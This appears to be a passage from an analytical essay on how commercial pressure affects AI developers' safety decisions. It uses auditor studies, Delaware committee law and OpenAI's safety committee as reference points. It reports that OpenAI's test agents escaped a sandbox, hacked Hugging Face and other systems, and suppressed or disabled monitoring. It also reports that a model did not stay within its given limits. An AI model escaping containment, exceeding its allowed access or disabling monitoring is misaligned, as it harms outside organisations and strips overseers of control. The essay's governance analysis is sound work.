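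Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that payment had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change. The effect on emissions also depended on an active regulator, which had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. Plants would have had less reason to clean up if more accurate reports had no consequences.

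A reward for accuracy did not remove the bias in the valuation experiment, but better incentives removed most of the false reporting in Gujarat. The most likely explanation is that many auditors in Gujarat knew their reports were false. They could start telling the truth once it paid better, but people who sincerely believe a biased estimate do not know what to correct. The new system in Gujarat also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, while the agents in the valuation experiment still had a client.

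The Gujarat study is therefore better evidence about dishonest checkers than about honest experts. Still, it shows that changing how outside checkers are appointed, paid and monitored can change what they report, even when the same firms do the work.

### How far this applies to AI developers

None of these studies involved people judging AI models, so they cannot show how large the bias would be when a developer judges whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are adequate. But a small bias could have a larger effect on releases, because a developer can release a model if it gets a favourable answer to either question.

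Suppose neutral staff would judge 21% of borderline models to be below the threshold and would independently judge the safeguards good enough 21% of the time. If either judgment were enough to allow release, they would release about 38% of the models. If a conflict raised both figures to 29%, as in the auditors' experiment, they would release about 50%. An 8-point bias on each question would produce a 12-point bias in the final decision. The real figures could be much higher or lower.

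AI developers also get less feedback than most people in these studies could have received. The median repeat visit in Gujarat came 10 days after the original audit, and Carpenter's team could count drugs that later caused serious problems. AI disasters may be too rare to give a developer's staff comparable feedback.

Fear for their employer's reputation probably makes staff more cautious, but it may not be enough. The former Arthur Andersen auditors had just seen their firm shut down, yet those working for the company were still more lenient than those working for the investor.

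Loyalty to a role could also make some staff more cautious. If a developer gave one team the job of arguing against release, its members might exaggerate the danger for the same reason that buyers' agents undervalued the company. In the valuation experiment, the two sides' errors largely cancelled out, and the average of the sellers' and buyers' figures was $13.7 million, close to the professors' $14 million. This is a reason to hear from both sides before deciding. However, a team arguing for delay would need comparable influence, and the people making the final decision would still work for a company that wanted to launch.

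A difference between a developer's results and an independent evaluator's results on the same AI model would be hard to interpret as evidence of bias. The independent evaluator might find less danger only because the developer had better tools, more time or access to a version of the model without safeguards.

A better test would repeat the auditors' experiment with people who evaluate AI models. Researchers could give them identical test records, tell a random half that they worked for the developer and the rest that they worked for a regulator, and ask whether the model had reached the threshold. This would isolate how the role affects their interpretation of evidence, but not how it affects which tests they choose to run.

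Repeat testing would also be less conclusive for AI than in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same pollutants at the same place as the auditor. A second team of AI evaluators could repeat a developer's test and get the same result, but both teams would be wrong if the test was a poor guide to what attackers could do.

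## What AI developers' own decisions show

AI developers' own decisions are more direct evidence about commercial pressure than studies of auditors and drug trials, but they are harder to interpret. Much of the record comes from press reports, company statements and a lawsuit whose claims have not been tested in court. Even where the facts are clear, nobody can observe what the same staff would have decided with no money at stake.

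The commercial stakes are large. In late September 2026, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, a projection from its current sales, was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither figure is audited. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and press reports in August described the company as heading for a stock market listing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

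At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would take in about $1.3 billion a week. Delaying a new model by a week would cost much less than that, because the older models would stay on sale. But a company that is raising money also wants to show investors that it is growing and keeping up with rivals, so a delay could matter more than the lost sales alone.

### Shorter tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Staff told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

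In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4 two years earlier. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Both reports relied heavily on anonymous sources, but OpenAI did not dispute that testing had become faster. Automation could explain some of the change, since a computer can run tests in an afternoon that once took a team several weeks. Automation helps less with the kind of danger the GPT-4 tester described, which people found by trying things nobody had thought of before. The reports are good evidence that launch dates limited testing time, but much weaker evidence that the tests missed anything important.

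### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival's system is high-risk and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

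The reasoning for relaxing safeguards when a rival's are weaker is that strong safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can use another. Suppose OpenAI requires a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filter stops 80%. OpenAI could then lower its requirement to 85%, which is still more protective than the rival's filter.

How much danger OpenAI's change adds depends on how attackers behave. If someone makes one attempt on each model, and the filters fail independently, the chance of getting past at least one filter rises from about 21% to 32%. If attackers can keep trying until they get through the rival's filter, the change adds almost no danger. OpenAI would have to judge which case is more realistic, and it would save time and money by choosing the second.

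The clause lets the least careful developer influence the standard that a more careful one applies. But it is only a permission, so its existence does not show that commercial pressure has changed any decision.

Anthropic changed its framework in a similar direction in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

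Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because less careful companies would carry on and set the pace. That could be right. If Anthropic's research helps other companies make their models safer, a long pause might harm the public as well as lose Anthropic money. But a company worried only about revenue would have reached the same conclusion. Anthropic made the original pledge in 2023, when it had far less revenue and less competition. Both have grown since, so it is impossible to tell from the change of policy alone whether revenue or competition mattered more.

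### Decisions to stop

Developers have also made decisions that went against their immediate commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the first three in the table themselves, and the Wall Street Journal reported the fourth.

| Decision in 2026 | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (announced 18 August). | In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. |
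| Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused higher-risk training for several weeks (announced 31 August). | Anthropic had disclosed that its models breached three organisations during badly configured tests. |
| OpenAI paused training and other work in which its most capable models use tools (September). | An agent in training had got past a network filter. |
| OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September). | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given. |

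These decisions are evidence that developers don't always put speed first, but the first three followed incidents. The fourth is closer to foresight, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model's public release, though it had also had a summer of incidents to learn from.

Commercial interests may also have favoured caution in all four cases. Customers do not want an agent that ignores its limits, and an agent that escapes a test can damage the developer's own systems. A developer would face a harder choice with a model that does exactly what its users ask and so could help one of them make a weapon. Customers would have little reason to avoid it, and the developer might lose sales by holding it back. None of the four decisions tested whether OpenAI or Anthropic would accept that loss.

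### A disputed threshold call

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as high-risk for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by not following its own framework, which the group read as requiring extra safeguards for a model at that risk level.

OpenAI said this reading was wrong. According to Fortune (2026), the company said extra safeguards are necessary only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

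The decision to do without the extra safeguards therefore depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy. According to Fortune, OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this, so it used proxy tests, which measure something easier to measure that staff think is related. The company's own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, confirmed the conclusion.

A proxy test can reduce doubt without removing it. Suppose staff initially see a 30% chance that a model has long-range autonomy, and the proxy tests would miss it a quarter of the time but never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 10%. If the tests would miss it half the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. Someone still has to estimate how often the tests miss and decide how much remaining doubt is acceptable. At OpenAI, the people who made these judgments worked for the company that wanted to release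 the model.

OpenAI would probably pass deferential review here. It ran tests, consulted experts and published its reasons, and nothing public suggests that its staff were insincere. Strict review would be much harder to pass, because OpenAI would have to show that the model lacked an ability the company could not directly measure.

The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's case. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised the company for neither admitting that it had departed from its plan nor updating the plan before the release. If OpenAI had published its interpretation before it knew how the model performed, it would have been much harder to suspect that the results had shaped it. The interpretation could still be reasonable, because a model that can find security flaws but loses track of its task after an hour is probably less dangerous than one that can keep going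 for days.

Later events do not settle the dispute either. OpenAI's agents carried out a days-long attack in July, but they ran on newer models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* identifies these as GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model.

### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. It had put them in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI said they had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

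Neither side disputes that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. This admission is more revealing than the attack, because even a careful company can fail to predict a new kind of accident. If the researchers had asked for better monitoring before July, someone at OpenAI decided to go ahead without it, and the reasons would be some of the best available evidence on commercial pressure.

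The attack involved a decision about safeguards during testing, and no launch depended directly on that decision. The commercial pressure would have come from wanting to develop the next model quickly. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to remove some protections during the tests, since evaluators cannot measure a model's capabilities if it refuses the tasks. But a model without those protections needs stronger containment, and OpenAI's containment failed.

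### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It makes these claims about the period before the attack:

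- OpenAI knew that its models could behave unpredictably and take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task.
- It assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but it did not follow its own internal policies.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had left the testing environment and were misusing other organisations' resources.
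- It continued testing despite evidence that its security could not contain the models.

The complaint adds that OpenAI did not learn it had lost control until days later, when Hugging Face told the company about the attack. It also describes other incidents, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, mentions another incident, in June, in which an agent hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics.

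According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases OpenAI reported to the state, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor.

These allegations differ in how much they would reveal about commercial pressure. Missing the warning signs would show that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, but if staff saw the signs and chose to carry on, the state would have a much stronger argument that speed mattered more to the company than safety. The complaint says OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, which leaves both possibilities open.

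The claim about culture is also an inference about motive. The complaint's introduction supports it by citing OpenAI's actions, and does not quote any manager who rejected a safeguard because it would cause delay. The state makes all its factual claims "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for what a party believes but may not know at first hand. Bonta was less guarded a few days later, when his newsletter said that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

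Florida had made a similar claim about motive in its own lawsuit in June, when its Attorney General blamed harm to ChatGPT's users on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". That case concerns matters such as addiction among minors, so even a victory for Florida would reveal little about how OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities.

### The legal grounds

California's complaint lists two general laws on its title page. The first, the state's Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second, public nuisance law, covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Here the state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

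California is suing on behalf of the public, so both claims avoid the obstacles that stockholders face in Delaware. The state does not have to show that any director had a conflict of interest, and a judge who weighs the harm from testing against its value is examining the merits of what OpenAI did.

The state could therefore win without proving that OpenAI wanted to grow faster. For example, it could show that OpenAI's statements about monitoring were misleading, regardless of whether the company had skimped on monitoring to save time or had believed that its system worked. The court might never rule on the allegation most relevant to commercial conflicts.

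The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit and its for-profit company, would together owe $400,000. A court could count violations differently, but penalties on that scale would mean little to OpenAI. The state's more important requests are for the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. To calculate those profits, the court would have to examine what OpenAI gained by testing as it did, so this part of the case might produce evidence about money even if the rest does not.

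### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. The company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and much more spending on its ability to intervene.

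OpenAI is right that it isn't alone. According to NPR, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they should not have. If companies with different managers and habits have the same problem, the cause may be that agents are hard to contain rather than that one company has a bad culture. But all three companies are competing to release better models, so the cause could equally be commercial pressure, and comparing the companies cannot show which explanation is right.

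The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI has cooperated. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, Myrow reports. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can brief officials several times and still withhold the documents that would show how it made its decisions.

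Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company that cared only about its reputation would have been tempted to withhold this. If such disclosures are mainly used in lawsuits against the developer, other developers may disclose less, and outside reviewers would know less. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring such reports, so that a developer gains nothing by staying silent.

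California also has interests in this dispute. According to the Los Angeles Times, investment in AI has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. That gives officials a reason to be lenient with the industry. Bonta, as an elected politician, may also gain from confronting an unpopular company. Neither interest is much evidence for or against the allegations.

### The dismissal of three researchers

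At the start of October 2026, between the attack and the lawsuit, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter to the company's board and safety committees, the three then wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and called on OpenAI to protect open discussion of safety.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduces in full. They said an investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that reason. They gave no further details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

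The researchers deny mishandling information outside established procedures. They also deny leaking to The Information, a news outlet, about new model designs that make an AI system's reasoning harder to monitor. Their individual accounts differ:

- Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. The company had given her that access for recruiting, she said, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it. She opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.
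- Korbak had communicated with outside safety evaluators during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, he believed that OpenAI's policies and norms allowed this.
- Balesni was working on keeping advanced models possible to monitor, which involved a lot of contact with people outside the company. The letter says that board members and executives supported this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

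The public record does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. A company that had just suffered a serious security failure would have good reasons to be strict about confidential information, but also reasons to get rid of employees who were telling outsiders about its problems. If Wang's account is accurate, she made a mistake and reported it at once, which seems a minor reason to dismiss someone, but OpenAI says there was more to the matter.

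It would help to know whether OpenAI also dismissed employees who handled information in similar ways but had not criticised its safety work. That would make its explanation more convincing, whereas retaliation would look more likely if those employees kept their jobs.

The dismissals could affect safety decisions even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. The letter says employees no longer know what they can discuss with outside experts. An employee who doubts a test result might say nothing, and the people deciding on a release would hear less of the evidence against it. OpenAI could reduce that risk without reopening the three cases by stating clearly what staff can share and with whom. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and it agreed with the letter that the whole industry should commit to keeping its models monitorable.

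### The missing comparison

Nearly all the cases against developers became public because something went wrong or someone complained. Outsiders may never hear that a developer delayed a model for a month because of a worrying test result, and they won't hear of most reckless decisions that did no harm. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how often commercial pressure affects a decision.

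The state's figure of more than 80 losses of control is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty would be 0.8% of 10,000 tests but 0.008% of a million. A comparison with an equally capable laboratory that had no products to sell would also help, but no such laboratory exists. Universities and government bodies test AI systems, but the companies at the frontier are all commercial or depend on commercial partners.

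Researchers could make a better comparison using one developer's own records. They could collect every borderline decision its staff made about thresholds and safeguards, including those that led to a delay, and compare the decisions from just before a rival's launch with those from quieter times. If staff favoured release more often just before a rival's launch, commercial pressure would be a plausible explanation.

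The numbers would be small. If staff gave the favourable answer in seven of ten borderline calls in the first group and five of ten in the second, the difference could easily be due to chance. Staff might also have examined different kinds of model in the two periods. Internal messages would help to explain individual decisions, particularly if they showed a manager refusing a request for more time because of the launch date. At OpenAI, such a message could also be evidence that the company had breached its mission-only clause on safety decisions.

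California's lawsuit is one way such records could come out. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that court cases often reveal how technology companies work, unless they settle before trial.

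## Independent board committees as a remedy

Delaware judges restore deference to a conflicted decision when directors with no stake in it have properly approved it. An AI developer could similarly give decisions about thresholds and safeguards to an independent board committee. OpenAI already has a committee that can stop a release. But in the corporate cases, some committees that looked independent still gave the interested party what it wanted, so judges examine how a committee behaved as well as how the company set it up.

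### What judges ask of a committee

Before they give weight to a committee's approval, Delaware courts have looked for these conditions:

1. The members have no ties that would make it hard for them to oppose the interested party.
2. The committee can refuse, and the interested party cannot get around the refusal.
3. The committee chooses its own lawyers and financial advisers.
4. Its members know the material facts that the interested party knows.
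5. They actually use their power.

UOP's outside directors failed the fourth condition because nobody showed them the study of what Signal could afford to pay. Lynch's committee failed the second because Alcatel threatened to make a hostile offer at a lower price.

The outcome of *Kahn v. Tremont* (1997) depended largely on the choice of advisers. Harold Simmons controlled Tremont, which bought a large block of shares from another of his companies after a three-member committee approved the purchase. The committee's advisers had previously worked for companies connected with Simmons. The committee's chairman had once been a well-paid consultant to those companies, and the other two members left most of the work to him. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the committee's approval did not shift the burden of proof to the plaintiff.

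Courts are even stricter with special litigation committees, which companies form to decide whether to pursue a lawsuit against their own directors. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), such a committee must prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. Even then, judges may decide for themselves whether to dismiss the case. A reviewer of AI safety decisions could likewise give weight to a good committee's conclusion while keeping the right to question it.

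### Southern Peru and the power to refuse

Grupo México owned about 54% of Southern Peru, a copper company listed in New York. In 2004 it proposed selling Southern Peru its privately held mining business, Minera México, for about $3.1 billion in new Southern Peru shares. A committee of Southern Peru's directors hired Goldman Sachs and a leading law firm, and spent about eight months on the proposal.

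Goldman's central estimate of Minera's value was about $1.7 billion, well below the asking price. The committee could have rejected the deal or offered far fewer shares. Instead, it accepted a different way of comparing the two companies, which treated Southern Peru's own shares as worth less than their market price. On that view, Minera was a fair exchange for shares that Southern Peru could have sold to investors at their market value, about $3.1 billion in cash.

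In *In re Southern Peru* (2011), Chancellor Leo Strine said the committee had fallen into a "controlled mindset", treating the controller's proposal as the only option and looking for ways to justify it. The board had contributed by asking the committee to evaluate the deal without clearly telling it to negotiate or consider alternatives. One member also worked for the owners of another large stockholder, which wanted help selling its shares.

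Strine awarded $1.347 billion in damages before interest, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the award in 2012 in *Americas Mining*. The committee's members did not have to pay any of it, because the company's charter exempted them from damages for carelessness.

A safety committee could mistakenly treat a launch date as settled. If managers present a finished model and ask which safeguards it needs, members may spend the meeting choosing between filters and never consider whether to release the model at all. Members should also be suspicious if staff propose a new way to interpret a test after getting an unwelcome result.

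### Oracle and social ties

*In re Oracle* (2003) concerned ties that had little to do with money. Stockholders claimed that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, and three other directors had sold shares knowing that the company would miss its forecasts. Ellison had sold about $900 million worth. Oracle appointed two new directors, both Stanford professors, to a special litigation committee. They interviewed 70 people, wrote a report of more than 1,100 pages and recommended ending the lawsuit.

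Strine, then a vice chancellor, refused. One of the accused directors was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee's members. Another was a prominent donor to the university, and Ellison had given it millions and discussed giving more. Strine reasoned that friendship, gratitude and loyalty to an institution can influence people as much as money does. He needed to find only that the professors had failed to prove their independence, not that they had acted dishonestly.

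The committee may well have been right about the lawsuit, since the defendants later won without a trial. Oracle had to keep litigating a claim that failed. A similar rule for AI safety would sometimes delay models that a committee had correctly judged to be safe.

People who satisfy the rule would also be hard to find. Many experts on dangerous AI capabilities have worked for a developer, taught people who do, or accepted research money from one. Excluding everyone with such a tie could leave a committee with no members who understand the tests. Under a workable rule, eligibility would depend on how recent and how close a person's ties are, and at least one expert on the committee would have none.

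### Whether committees change outcomes

Studies of controlling stockholders give some support to the idea that a committee's power matters. After a 2001 Delaware ruling, a controller could buy out the minority through either a merger or a tender offer. A committee could block a merger, and judges reviewed it for entire fairness. In a tender offer, the controller bought shares directly from stockholders and could largely avoid that review, and a committee could only advise the stockholders. Guhan Subramanian's *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* (2007) found that minority stockholders gained less, on average, in tender offers than in mergers.

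That result fits the view that a committee gets a better price when it can refuse the deal and a judge will examine it. But the controllers chose the method themselves and may have preferred tender offers at companies where minority shareholders would have received less anyway. The study also cannot separate the effect of the committee's veto from that of stricter judges.

In *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions* (2021), Fernán Restrepo found that controllers used a committee together with a minority vote much more often after the *MFW* ruling, but he found no clear change in what minority stockholders gained. Supporters of deference can point out that less scrutiny from judges did not visibly hurt the minority, and sceptics that the added procedures did not visibly help it. Both effects might also have occurred and cancelled out.

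In *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees* (2009), Minor Myers found that special litigation committees pursued or settled claims against at least one defendant in roughly 40% of cases. Many lawyers had assumed that these committees almost always protected their fellow directors.

This shows that directors do not automatically side with their colleagues, but not that they made the right choice in the other 60% of cases or that the settlements were large enough. Companies form these committees mainly when a lawsuit is serious, so a high rate of action might partly reflect strong claims. For AI, the figure is a reason not to dismiss committees as a formality, but it is weak evidence of how often one would stop a dangerous model.

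### The powers of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman was one of its four members, and the committee could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the authority to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

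The agreement the California Attorney General negotiated in October 2025 preserved and extended these powers. Under paragraph 9, OpenAI's for-profit company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. Paragraph 10 bars the chair from the company's board but lets him attend all its meetings and receive the same information as its directors. Paragraph 11 lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally block its release.

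The power to go beyond the thresholds matters because the company writes those thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. Among other differences, the new document says OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and it mostly covers models released to the public rather than those used inside the company.

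The older framework had gaps too. OpenAI had said it would add safeguards for "critical" capabilities to the framework before any model reached them, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company gave GPT-6 Astra that label for its hacking ability without having done so. A committee that could only check whether OpenAI had followed its framework would have had no written standard for Astra's safeguards, but this committee could still have set its own conditions.

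On paper, the committee easily meets the test of having power to refuse. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security, so the scope of that power is unclear. Pausing a public release clearly counts, and running a hacking test with fewer protections probably should, but managers might treat the test as ordinary research and never ask for approval.

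The committee's place within OpenAI may also leave its members vulnerable to replacement. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and most of that board's members are also directors of the company. The California agreement requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but that requirement does not mention changes to its membership. If the board can replace members freely, it could weaken the committee without changing its powers.

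### Its members and their ties

Kolter holds no vote on the company's board. Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, sit on both boards. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), written with AI assistance, described both men as committee members in June. Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer who also sits on both boards, was on the committee in 2024, but the article's profile of her does not mention it.

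In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a researcher who studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Like Kolter, he can observe the company's board meetings but not vote. If Seligman is still a member, three of the committee's five members are also directors of the company. Under simple majority voting, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of one of those three to stop a release.

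The wider Foundation board still overlaps heavily with the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight Foundation directors, and the Foundation added two more in July 2026, both of whom also joined the company's board. Assuming nobody has left, the Foundation now has eleven directors, including Christiano, and nine of them sit on both boards.

Paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's agreement required that, within a year, at least one "current" nonprofit director besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano meets that condition if "current" means in office at the deadline, but not if it means already a director in October 2025. Either way, his appointment serves the rule's purpose by adding a director who owes no duty to the company's investors.

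OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. That aim is sensible for most business decisions, but it fits badly with a safety rule that requires directors to ignore commercial success. The same people must consider investors' returns in one discussion and disregard them in the next. The agreement requires yearly training on these two sets of duties, but the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

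A judge following *Oracle* would also want to know about members' other connections. D'Angelo's company runs Poe, an app that offers models from OpenAI and its competitors, so he has a business interest in access to new models. But he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and is the only director from that board who still has a seat, which suggests he can oppose management. The judge might also ask whether OpenAI funds research at Kolter's university, Carnegie Mellon.

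The members' finances are harder to assess. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders cannot tell whether members are allowed to own stock in the company or its suppliers. Altman reportedly holds no OpenAI equity, but he is no longer on the committee. All the members also serve a foundation whose stake in OpenAI is now worth nearly $200 billion.

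### Christiano's appointment

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has the expertise to question a test result himself, which D'Angelo and Nakasone may lack, but he also has former colleagues at the company he oversees. The announcement does not say whether he kept any OpenAI stock.

He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. According to a footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will recuse himself, as an adviser, from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The recusal presumably covers only his government job, since he could hardly do his committee work if it applied there too. It protects the government from a conflict of interest, but it does not address his ties to OpenAI when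 the committee meets, and the government loses one of its experts on those matters.

Christiano's stated views make easy deference less likely. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these were rough personal beliefs. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

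A commenter on the LessWrong version of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* thought that associating with OpenAI committed him to not speaking honestly about AI companies. That charge seems too strong, since Christiano had just criticised the industry in public. But a director does have to keep company secrets, and may soften his criticism to remain useful inside the company. The public would then lose an independent critic and have to trust that he was making the same arguments in private.

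### Staff and information

The committee's members are part-time. Lopatto and Field report that Kolter, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, said the company has about 200 people working on safety, but they work for the business whose decisions the committee reviews. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, though it may have some it hasn't announced.

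Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit employed people to research AI safety. He said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A committee can oversee research without employing researchers, but its members need someone who can rerun a test or read the raw results and who doesn't report to the company's managers.

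The Foundation could fix this without new legislation. Under paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's agreement, the company must provide the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. Staff borrowed from the company might still worry about their careers there, so the committee would do better to hire its own staff with some of the Foundation's money.

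Getting information on time may be an even bigger problem. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* quotes OpenAI's 2024 statement that company leaders would brief the newly independent committee on safety evaluations for major releases. If members depend on those briefings, managers decide which problems they hear about. Managers may leave out an important problem without meaning to hide it, because they consider it too small to mention.

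A committee that heard about the first warning before the Hugging Face attack would have had two weeks to intervene. According to Not For Private Gain's account of OpenAI's disclosures, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack began a few days later.

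OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee. If members knew and let the tests continue, the attack raises doubts about their judgment. If they did not know, the problem was how information reached them, and more independent members would not have helped. The committee later oversaw the investigation, which is a normal task for independent directors, but it may have had to examine its own role.

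### Known refusals

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers propose.

Kolter did not say which models were delayed or for how long, at least in the passages that Not For Private Gain quotes and summarises. Those details matter because a two-day delay to finish a report does little commercial harm, whereas a month's delay while a rival launches would be a real test of the committee's authority. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee never asked for anything expensive.

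OpenAI's most prominent decision to hold back a model concerned GPT-6.1 Astra. At the time, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised limits and making it persist when a task became difficult. Astra had improved on persistence. Public accounts do not show whether the committee asked for the decision, approved it or simply heard about it. If managers decided alone, that is to their credit, but it is not evidence of what the committee would do when managers want to launch.

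### Anthropic, Google and Meta

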